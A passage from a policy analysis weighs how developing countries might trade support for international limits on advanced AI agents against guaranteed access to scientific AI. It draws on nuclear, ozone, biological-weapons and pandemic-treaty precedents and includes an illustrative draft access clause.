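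It is harder to show that the promise persuaded states to join. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes that almost all states have signed, with Israel, India and Pakistan among the exceptions. But many governments joined because they feared a neighbour's bomb or because a superpower pressed them, and some states outside the treaty could still get nuclear help. Pakistan receives IAEA technical help. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries that don't accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. Brazil wanted nuclear technology but refused to join until 1998 because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

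One benefit promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became worthless before anybody received it. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so members promised in Article V to share the gains from peaceful explosions at low cost. The technique proved dirty and uneconomic, and its promoters abandoned it.

Article IV has lasted better, but members still disagree about its scope. Iran insists that it enriched uranium to near weapons grade only for civilian purposes. President Trump has claimed that the United States and Israel began the war against Iran in February 2026 to stop it from building a bomb, according to The Indian Express' *UN Conference to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*. The dispute between Iran and the United States deadlocked the treaty's review conference in May, the third in a row to fail. Goodman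 (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional issue decide these meetings. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, lists peaceful uses among the disputes still open in November. An exemption for scientific AI would invite the same dispute if each state could decide for itself which of its systems were scientific.

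### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested whether peaceful nuclear help made weapons more likely, using more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. India, the usual example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

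In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a link between weapons efforts and the IAEA's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into fuel and handle it after use. Such aid is a small part of the agency's work, and the finding gives no reason to worry about aid to cancer clinics.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a critical reply to Fuhrmann. Matthew Kroenig has argued in his own research that the danger lies in sensitive help, such as building a plant that can make bomb material. A government that already wants the option of a bomb also has a good reason to seek civilian deals, so its ambition may be the cause of the help and not the result.

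In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller instead studied countries that were running or building nuclear power reactors. They were not significantly more likely than others to seek weapons, and those that did were not significantly more likely to succeed. According to his Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, more than 15 countries have sought the bomb since the first power reactor started up in the mid-1950s. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) already had an energy programme, and only Argentina had a working power reactor.

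Miller accepts that reactors give a country skills and plutonium. But they also make a weapons effort easier to detect, because foreign suppliers and inspectors visit and intelligence agencies know which buildings to watch. In declassified assessments, American analysts were less likely to underestimate the progress of countries that used an energy programme as cover. These countries were also more vulnerable to sanctions, which could leave them short of electricity because few suppliers sell reactors and fuel. Miller thinks this threat is an important reason why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

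Both results could be right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind and Miller counted power programmes. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases could shift either result.

The comparison supports sharing AI weather models more freely than chips, but it also raises a doubt about training, which the Group of 77 requests along with computing power. Engineers who have learned to build large models are like the scientists in Fuhrmann's study. In Miller's explanation, sharing was safe partly because suppliers could watch the recipient and cut it off, but developing countries want to avoid that kind of dependence.

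### Paying countries to give up CFCs

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut their use of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them could delay their cuts by ten years. India and China still did not join. They objected that rich countries had used most of the CFCs and that a few Western companies would own the replacements, so poorer countries would have to pay to repair damage they had hardly caused.

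In London in 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching from CFCs to other chemicals. They set it at $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Of the agreements considered here, this one offers the clearest evidence that a promised benefit changed a government's decision, though trade also mattered, because members had agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members.

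Donors pay into the fund on a fixed scale and settle the total every three years, so recipients can plan ahead. Seven donor countries and seven developing countries run it. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority on each side. Members accepted that developing countries' ability to make their cuts would depend on the money and technology arriving. If the help falls short, a developing country can notify the other members that it cannot comply, and they may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter.

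The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund started work on an interim basis in 1991, before enough states had ratified the London Amendment to bring it into force. By the mid-2020s donors had paid in more than $4.5 billion, and they agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, the largest so far. Several former Soviet states fell years behind, but the biggest donors mostly paid. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

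Technology transfer went less smoothly. Indian companies complained that the owners of a leading substitute would license it only at a very high price or with limits on exports. The fund could pay patent holders but could not force them to sell.

The concessions weakened restraint for a time. CFC production in developing countries grew during the grace period, and China became the largest producer. Atmospheric scientists later found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again after 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted. That success depended on detecting the cheating from a distance, with air samples from South Korea and Japan.

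### Biology without a fund

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and its Article X contains almost the same promise of exchange as the NPT's Article IV. The convention has no fund, no inspectors and only a handful of staff. Members can post offers and requests for help in a database. Individual governments also pay for laboratories and training abroad, often for their own reasons, so nobody can say how much of this help Article X has produced.

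Most of the argument has been about what suppliers withhold. Since 1985, an informal club called the Australia Group has coordinated its members' export controls on equipment and organisms useful for chemical or biological weapons. Iran, Cuba and others say these controls breach Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, and their complaint is part of a wider UN dispute over peaceful uses. The group's members reply that the convention also forbids helping anyone make a biological weapon, and that they refuse very few sales. Both sides can cite the convention accurately because the same equipment, such as a fermenter, can make vaccines or anthrax.

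At least once, a weapons programme has used material bought through ordinary, legal trade. In the 1980s an American culture collection sold Iraq strains of anthrax, and Iraq used one in its weapons work. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention by then but had not ratified it. The Soviet Union's secret programme, the largest known breach of the convention, relied little on foreign help.

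In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created an organisation to visit laboratories and oversee scientific cooperation. Members tried again in 2022 by setting up a working group whose tasks included finding a way to deliver on Article X, but the group had reached no agreement by the end of 2024.

Nearly 190 states have joined the convention despite its vague promise of exchange. Few of them wanted biological weapons, so they gave up little by joining, and the promise probably made little difference. Limits on agents would require many countries to give up more, so an equally vague promise would be less likely to persuade them.

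### Vaccines for virus samples

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under it, countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return get some of the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to about 20% of what they produce, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

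The members left the workings of this system to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they meant to finish by May 2026 but did not. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that on 13 November, after two more weeks of talks, the members reaffirmed their commitment to completing the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, lists three more rounds of talks between January and March. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*, countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex, so neither the duties nor the benefits exist yet.

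Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, says that developing countries want "ironclad guarantees" that sharing a pathogen sample will bring them the resulting drugs and vaccines. Some would put the genetic data in a database open only to users who sign contracts with the WHO. Rich countries want scientists to have quick and easy access. A strong example for their side is January 2020, when Chinese scientists put the coronavirus genome in a public database and vaccine developers started work at once. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes both positions.

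The negotiators have not even settled the definitions. At the September round they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

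The demand for guarantees has a precedent in pandemic flu. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after it learned that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would probably never get. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a scheme for pandemic flu. Vaccine makers that receive virus samples through the WHO's laboratories sign contracts in advance, usually promising part of what they produce in a future pandemic. Together, companies also pay about $28 million a year towards flu surveillance and preparedness. Most of that money has arrived, but there has been no flu pandemic since, so the promise of vaccines is untested.

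COVAX, a scheme to supply COVID-19 vaccines to every country, made a similar promise but delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had aimed for in 2021. Rich countries had bought up the early supplies, and India, a member of the Group of 77, halted exports from COVAX's largest supplier when its own cases surged that spring. Any government, rich or poor, is likely to serve its own people first in an emergency.

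Even if the annex were finished, it would not bind the United States, which is home to several of the largest vaccine makers and says it left the WHO in January 2026. US companies could still sign contracts directly with the WHO.

### Why some promises held

The ozone fund and the flu payments have worked better than the promises to share nuclear and biological technology, and they also had better systems for delivering the benefits.

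| Agreement | Money or goods in advance | Who controls delivery | What the givers gain | If delivery stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No; voluntary gifts each year | Mostly the suppliers, with some help through the IAEA | Inspections and fewer nuclear-armed states | No set remedy |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes; budgets for three years | Donors and developing countries, with equal seats | An ozone layer over their own people | Recipients are shielded from penalties until members meet |
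| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Each supplier | Little that depends on sharing | No set remedy |
| Pandemic flu scheme | Yes; contracts and yearly payments | The WHO, advised by experts from every region | Virus samples | Arbitration under the contracts |
| Pandemic Agreement | Planned, through contracts | Undecided | Early data on new pathogens | Undecided |

Whether the promise is kept probably depends most on what the givers gain from it. Americans who feared skin cancer needed refrigerators in China and India to stop leaking CFCs, so paying for new ones partly served their own interests. Flu-vaccine makers need samples from wherever the virus appears, which gives them a reason to offer something in return. But a country that refuses to sell fermenters to Iran loses very little, which helps explain why Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention went largely unfulfilled.

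The other features protect recipients when donors' interest weakens. Payment in advance helps even if a donor later changes its mind. Equal seats stop donors from spending the money on whatever their own companies sell, and a remedy gives a missed payment consequences.

Nuclear fuel supply has another kind of remedy. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, funded by about $150 million from governments and a private charity. A country can buy from the reserve at market prices if its supply is disrupted for political reasons and it has met its inspection obligations. No country appears to have needed it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* mentions the fuel bank and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, as models for a body that would spread access to advanced AI. The paper also warns that such a body might struggle to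 distribute general-purpose systems widely, because the same systems could be used for harm. Scientific AI mostly avoids that problem.

The pandemic talks show the drawback of making everything depend on the benefits. Waiting protects poorer countries from being bound to share samples in return for a promise that nobody has worked out. But nobody is bound to share anything in the meantime, and an Ebola epidemic was already under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in September. If negotiators delayed limits on agents until they had agreed every detail of access, developers could use that time to build the agents the limits would cover. The ozone negotiators handled this better by starting with a modest interim fund.

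### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The ozone fund gave countries a replacement for what they had given up, since a refrigerator with the new chemical kept food just as cold. An AI bargain would lack this advantage, because a weather model does not replace an agent that could do the accounts for a small firm in Lagos. The fund could also work out what it cost to convert a factory, but nobody could calculate, to both sides' satisfaction, how much growth Nigeria would lose by giving up a kind of agent that does not exist yet.

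Private companies own most advanced AI, as they did CFC substitutes and vaccines, and their ownership caused trouble in both cases. The flu scheme deals with this through contracts with the companies, which works because the WHO's laboratories have samples that the companies want. An AI developer needs no equivalent from a clinic in Malawi. It might want health records, but trading access to patients' data for a diagnostic tool would be a bad deal for most countries. The best substitute for the samples is the licence that a developer would need to work on frontier models under an agreement to limit agents. Governments could make sharing a condition of that licence.

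AI models also go out of date faster than the technologies promised in earlier treaties. A nuclear power station can run for forty years or more, and a factory only has to convert away from CFCs once, but an AI model can fall behind within months. Scholefield and colleagues report a view that regulators may need to revise their limits on training runs as often as every couple of months, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A list of promised models would age just as fast, and a treaty that named today's best protein predictor could end up like Article V, with a promise that members had technically kept but nobody wanted. The ozone treaty again offers a useful method, because its members can vote to tighten the cuts on chemicals already under control without asking every parliament to ratify the change.

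Ageing matters less for some scientific tools than for chatbots. A program that accurately checks X-rays for tuberculosis this year will probably still do so next year, unless the clinic buys a different X-ray machine or begins to see different kinds of patients.

Trained AI models are much easier to share than vaccines. A dose that goes to Ghana cannot also go to Germany, but copying a model costs almost nothing and leaves no one else with less. A government in a crisis would therefore have little reason to stop a foreign clinic from running its own copy. Computing time is limited in the way vaccine doses are, because a data centre can run only so many jobs at once. Countries that depended on hosted models might therefore be served last in an emergency.

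Cheating on AI limits is also harder to detect than cheating on CFC or nuclear agreements. Scientists could find illegal CFCs in the air over the Pacific, and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. But copying a model leaves the original in place, and a hidden training run is detectable mainly through its chips and electricity use. Donors who cannot confirm that recipients are keeping their side of the agreement have an easy excuse to stop paying, so inspection would help protect the benefits as well as the limits.

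### A draft access clause

A clause guaranteeing access to scientific AI could take most of its terms from these agreements. The wording and numbers below are illustrative. "Supplying members" are the states that license frontier AI companies.

1. The agreement shall enter into force when supplying members have paid three years' contributions into an access fund and have deposited with a trustee a working copy of each model on the first list.
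2. Supplying members shall give every developing-country member access to the listed scientific AI. The version shall be no more than six months older than the best one on sale in their own markets.
3. Supplying members shall require each company that holds a frontier licence to provide its listed models or to pay an equivalent sum into the fund.
4. A board with equal numbers of supplying members and developing countries shall run the fund and revise the list every six months. Each decision shall need a majority of both groups.
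5. The fund shall pay for staff, equipment, electricity and local data as well as software.
6. If a supplier stops delivering for 60 days, the trustee shall release its copy to the countries affected, and the fund shall pay another organisation to maintain it. Until delivery resumes, the supplying member shall lose its vote on the board. The affected countries may suspend their reports and inspection fees and refuse any tightening of the limits, but shall still obey the ceiling on agents.
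7. No member shall withdraw a health or farming tool that is already in use, even from a state that has broken the limits.

The first list should contain only models that already exist and are safe to release, such as weather models and ordinary protein-structure predictors. Negotiators could agree on it in weeks and leave the harder cases to the board. Regional centres would run models that can help to design pathogens, and supervised AI advisers for clinicians, under agreed safety rules. The trustee could therefore release copies of these models only to another such centre.

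Suppose a company stops supporting the X-ray software that Zambia's hospitals use, because the product loses money. Under the sixth paragraph, the hospitals would get a copy they could run themselves, and another team would maintain it. Without the fund, the copy would slowly become less reliable as the hospitals replaced their machines. Without the third paragraph, only the makers of scientific AI would have to share. A company could then avoid the duty by making none, which would leave all the sharing to the most public-spirited developers.

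A new government in a supplying state could stop paying altogether, and the American withdrawal from the WHO shows how quickly this can happen. The clause could not make the state pay again, but the three years of money already in the fund would give ministries time to find other suppliers or train their own staff. That would help hospitals by making the loss gradual instead of sudden.

The size of the fund would determine how much of the fifth paragraph could be carried out. If donors paid at the ozone fund's present rate, each of the Group of 77's 134 members would receive about $2.4 million a year on average. That could support a small team to adapt and maintain tools, but it would not electrify many clinics. At that rate of spending, the proposed $3 billion UN fund for AI would last about nine years.

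Recipients would still be in a weaker position than India was in 1990. If the ozone money had stopped, India could have kept using CFCs and the donors would have shared the damage, so they had a reason to keep paying. It would be unsafe to let a country build dangerous agents because a payment was late, so the sixth paragraph keeps the ceiling in force. Recipients could still refuse tighter limits, but that is a milder threat and would worry suppliers only if they wanted tighter limits. Most of the recipients' protection would have to come from the money and copies that suppliers had already handed over.

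## What developing countries' support is worth and what else they are offered

Suppliers will hand over money and models in advance only if they need something from the recipients. The American and Chinese governments need very little from developing countries to begin limiting AI agents, but they would need more each year the limits lasted, as chips spread and training became cheaper.

### A limit agreed by two governments

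The companies closest to building highly capable agents are American and Chinese, so those two governments could slow most of the work that the limits target. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles in 1972 through agreements that no other state signed. Each government can also restrain its own companies alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the American government halted the release of an Anthropic model in June 2026. At the Ottawa meeting the article describes, a policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, because Canada lacked the chips to back the demand. A developing country such as Malawi would have even less influence.

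However, no such deal on limits is in sight. The Center on International Cooperation describes the two powers' arrangement as narrow and focused on AI incidents, and notifying a rival of an accident does not prevent another. Washington's rejection of global governance also weakens the Group of 77, because a General Assembly resolution on AI is only a recommendation and 134 votes for limits would not bind the United States.

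States without a dangerous technology have occasionally helped to limit the states that have it. In 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years were ending, the nuclear powers wanted to extend it permanently and needed a majority of its members to agree. South Africa helped to broker a package that secured the majority and included a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the ban in September. The ban has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it. The developing countries had leverage in 1995 because the nuclear powers wanted something that only a vote could give them, but neither the United States nor China now needs anything comparable from a UN vote on AI agents.

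If the two powers agreed and wanted everyone else to follow, they might not need a treaty. In a 2004 resolution, the Security Council ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, and it could issue a similar order about agents. That takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. If the five permanent members and the three elected members from Europe and other Western states voted in favor, the powers would need one more vote, from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Japan sometimes holds an Asian seat and could supply it. But an order that most governments had no part in making would be harder to enforce. Some states took more than a decade to submit their first report on the 2004 resolution.

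A single country's support counts for more in smaller forums. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants it to agree on a single set of global AI principles. The G20 works by consensus, so India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Argentina could each block a text as members, but a non-member such as Zambia could not.

Developing countries may have the most influence through Beijing. Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported Xi Jinping's claim that China's new AI body answers "the call of the Global South". A government that wants to be seen as the champion of developing countries would find it awkward to refuse limits they had asked for. This is a guess, because the Group of 77 has never asked for such limits.

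### Cobalt and other minerals

At the General Assembly in September, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals. The Congo mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the suspension with quotas that October. The price more than doubled, so its government can move the market.

Congo's power over AI is much weaker. Chips contain only traces of cobalt. Most cobalt goes into batteries, so a boycott aimed at AI developers would mainly hurt makers of electric cars and phones. Chinese companies own many of the largest Congolese mines and refine most of the metal. The Congolese government also has goals it puts ahead of AI. In December 2025 it promised American companies preferential access to its minerals, in a partnership signed alongside a peace agreement with Rwanda. South Africa has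 a similar problem with its platinum, because the main buyers are carmakers.

China has shown how much leverage minerals can give a country. It refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, and when it announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025, the United States agreed to a trade truce within weeks. The Straits Times' *APEC chair China calls for upholding free trade at online ministerial meet* (2026) notes continuing Western criticism of such controls, which cover materials needed to make semiconductors. China's advantage comes more from its refineries than its mines, which explains why South Africa wants to process more of its minerals at home. Refineries take years to build, so African minerals will not give much leverage over the first limits on agents.

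A government that does have leverage from minerals can also use it in deals that don't involve AI agents, such as selling refined metal in return for chips or a power station. Minerals therefore improve what a country can get by staying outside the agreement, so others would have to offer it more to sign.

### Where forbidden agents could be built

Besides data centres and open models, Abungu and colleagues see workers in developing countries who rate AI systems' answers as a possible source of influence. This work gives their governments little power, because companies can move it to another country within weeks and increasingly use other AI systems to do it.

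Data centres matter more. A training run has no customers waiting for a reply, so a developer can put it wherever electricity is cheap and the rules are loose. Argentina is trying to be such a place. Besides limiting the liability of companies that operate agents, President Milei has promised them tax incentives. In October 2025 OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for an Argentine data centre project worth up to $25 billion.

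For now, a country that wants to host AI work that the limits forbid needs either chips that American law controls or Chinese chips that China wants for itself. If the United States and China both accepted limits, they could refuse to supply that country. They would still need help, from the first day, from countries through which chips pass. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling NVIDIA chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and customs officers there would be just as useful in keeping chips from a rogue developer.

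Refusing to host developers becomes more valuable as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level by about two thirds each year. Suppose that training a forbidden agent takes 100,000 chips today, at $30,000 each:

| Years after the limits begin | Chips needed | Cost of the chips |
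|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $3 billion |
| 1 | 33,000 | $1 billion |
| 3 | 3,700 | $110 million |
| 5 | 410 | $12 million |

At the start, only a few developing countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, could plausibly gather that many chips. After five years, the number of chips would be lower than the roughly 750 that each member of the Group of 77 could buy with an equal share of the proposed UN fund.

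The table probably exaggerates the fall in computing needed. Developers discover better methods partly by running large experiments, which a cap would stop, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods. If the computing needed fell by only a third each year, the agent would still take about 13,000 chips after five years, costing roughly $400 million. Saudi Arabia could easily afford that, but Malawi could not. The case for paying poor countries not to host agents therefore depends on how fast the computing needed for training would fall under a cap, which nobody has observed.

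### What China offers

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

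By November the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). At least seven of the 38 are outside the Group of 77, so more than 100 of the Group's members had not signed.

WAICO's purposes overlap with the Group's demands. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technology among WAICO's aims. WAICO's functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) adds that it will help countries coordinate their national strategies, run joint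 research and education projects, and introduce AI in industry and medicine. None of these accounts mentions a budget, inspectors, a power to bind members or a limit on agents.

An organisation can be influential without such powers. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article, argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI, although no G7 or European Union country signed at the start. It would most likely do so through standards. If Togo's hospitals bought equipment that followed WAICO's standards, and those standards suited Chinese suppliers best, switching suppliers later would be expensive. That would be a mild form of the dependence that the South Centre warns against.

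So far the definite offer is small. The day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That is about 38 places for each of the Group's other members if shared equally. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official was still asking for affordable access to computing power and models at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. Iran has particular reasons to ask, since American sanctions shut it out of most other supplies.

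China's offer is attractive mainly because China publicly asks for so little. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the UN's Dialogue in July that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). But Beijing has not ruled out combining access with safety. In his Shanghai speech, Xi also called for AI to stay under human control. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese experts, outlines a UN-centred system and covers both preventing major global risks and equal access to AI. China could therefore support an exchange of limits for benefits without contradicting much of what it has already said.

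### What the United States offers

The American offer is a sales programme. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete AI packages, made up of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell it to. If the government chooses a proposal, federal agencies can help with loans, guarantees, investment or technical advice. The order mentions health care, farming and education among the possible uses, so a package could contain much of the scientific AI that an exemption would protect.

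The order's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A buyer would have to follow American export controls and pay, sometimes with borrowed money. It would get more capable technology than a training course provides, without being asked to limit AI agents. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios added a Tech Corps, which is meant to send Peace Corps volunteers to help partner countries use American AI.

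Washington also runs Pax Silica, an initiative begun in December 2025 to protect the supply of AI and chips against China. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. The European Union has joined too, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which also says China has invited the European Commission into WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* calls the two bodies competitors, but reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO as well.

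A country can accept help from both sides, at least for now. Pakistan became a founding member of WAICO a year after an army-run Pakistani company signed a $500 million minerals agreement with an American firm. Countries did the same during the Cold War. When the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union.

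The same history suggests that developing countries can bargain hardest while the United States and China are competing for their support, but that competition makes limits on agents unlikely. If the two powers agreed on limits, they could decide together what countries outside the agreement could still buy, and a country that had been choosing between two suppliers would have something closer to one. Developing countries would therefore do better to settle the terms of access before such an agreement.

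### Models that anyone can download

Many governments and companies already have an alternative to both offers, because they can download open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these trailed the best closed models by about four months.

Open models may be free to download, but the largest need expensive hardware to run. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory. An NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 35 chips, which cost about $1 million. That is more than twice the 16 chips above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require inspection. Smaller open models run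 on a single machine, and a clinic's adviser may need nothing larger. The four-month estimate also describes general ability, and a model can score well on general tests while giving poor answers in Hausa.

The effect of agent limits on this supply depends mostly on whether they forbid release. If developers could publish the weights of any model below the ceiling, poor countries might gain, because the leading companies would stop at the ceiling and open models would reach it some months later. The best legal model in the world would then be free to anyone who could run it. Closing the gap might take longer than four months, because some developers improve open models by training them on the answers of closed ones, which would no longer be getting better.

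If the rules instead stopped companies from publishing capable general models, people could keep the copies they already have. Those copies would not fall further behind, because the most capable models would no longer be improving. But people would get no new models that handle Hausa better, have fewer security flaws or cost less to run.

China has more influence over which of these happens than any developing country, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. If Beijing stayed out of the agreement and its companies kept releasing models, non-members would have a good alternative. Members would find it hard to keep those models out, since anyone can copy a file across a border. If Beijing joined and stopped the releases, that alternative would get worse for every country at once, and many would sign for that reason rather than because they had received anything.

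China has a reason to resist an agreement to stop open models, which are a large part of what it can offer developing countries. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in November, its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, said that China encourages open-source AI development, The Straits Times reports. Developing countries could join China in demanding a right to publish any model below the ceiling. For a country with programmers, that right would be worth more than guaranteed access to scientific AI. But users can remove a released model's safeguards, so the ceiling might have to be lower for open models than for supervised ones.

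### What would win over different countries

The least developed countries, of which there are about forty, have the fewest alternatives and roughly a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. None was on the original list of the Finnish–Norwegian appeal to control frontier AI, but Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement within about two weeks of its launch. That may show that they prefer an offer of access to a call for controls, though China had also invited them and an ambassador could sign quickly.

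These countries would find an offer attractive if it paid for people and electricity. The $3 billion that Guterres wants for all developing countries would come to about $75 million each if it went only to the least developed, more than three times what each country would get if the whole Group of 77 shared it equally. The offer should include scientific AI as a service, with staff to adapt a malaria or harvest model and keep it working. The least developed countries would give up little growth by accepting limits on agents, so their agreement should be cheap, but few people would build a dangerous agent in a country like Togo in the next few years even without limits. Rich countries would mostly be paying for votes now and for a refusal to host developers later.

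India and Brazil are much harder to persuade. Both are building national models, and Brazil has moved towards China as a founding member of WAICO, while India has moved towards the United States by joining Pax Silica. India's government has gathered about 38,000 AI processors that researchers and start-ups can rent cheaply. If a single laboratory could use them all at once, and each matched an H100, it would take about seven hours to pass the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training. No laboratory can, because the processors are of several kinds and belong to many companies, but a ban at that level would still affect India almost immediately.

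An attractive offer to India would therefore have to start with a ceiling that is the same for everyone and well above what Indian companies are now building, with no American or Chinese veto over Indian projects. A reliable supply of chips would help too. Brazil might care more about open models and a vote in the organisation that sets the rules, given what it has joined. The scientific exemption matters to both countries because their drug and climate researchers would not need foreign approval. Guaranteed access to other countries' scientific models would add little, since Indian and Brazilian universities can already use or build most of them. India might prefer to supply poorer countries with its own models and its experience of working in many languages, which would bring it influence and goodwill.

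The Gulf states have money, cheap energy and growing numbers of advanced chips, so their cooperation already matters. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, it relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates in July 2026 after they supported it in the war with Iran. The Emirates gained access to chips by being a useful ally, without promising anything about AI agents.

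Scientific AI would be a poor reward for states that can afford to buy it themselves. They would be more interested in a guaranteed supply of chips and approval to host large computing centres, where inspectors could monitor permitted work for several countries. They could also pay for benefits to other countries. At the G20 summit in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI in Africa, a third of what Guterres wants for his whole fund. Such a programme could support the exchange if the money went through a common fund, but it could undercut the exchange if African governments could get the same help without accepting any limits.

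As long as the Gulf depends on American chips, Washington can enforce a limit there by threatening to withhold export licences. InfoCom reports that Huawei presented a system at July's conference in Shanghai that links many chips to train large models. If Huawei exported many such systems and they were comparable to American equipment, Abu Dhabi could host developers without asking Washington, and a limit on agents would need China's agreement as well as the Emirates'.
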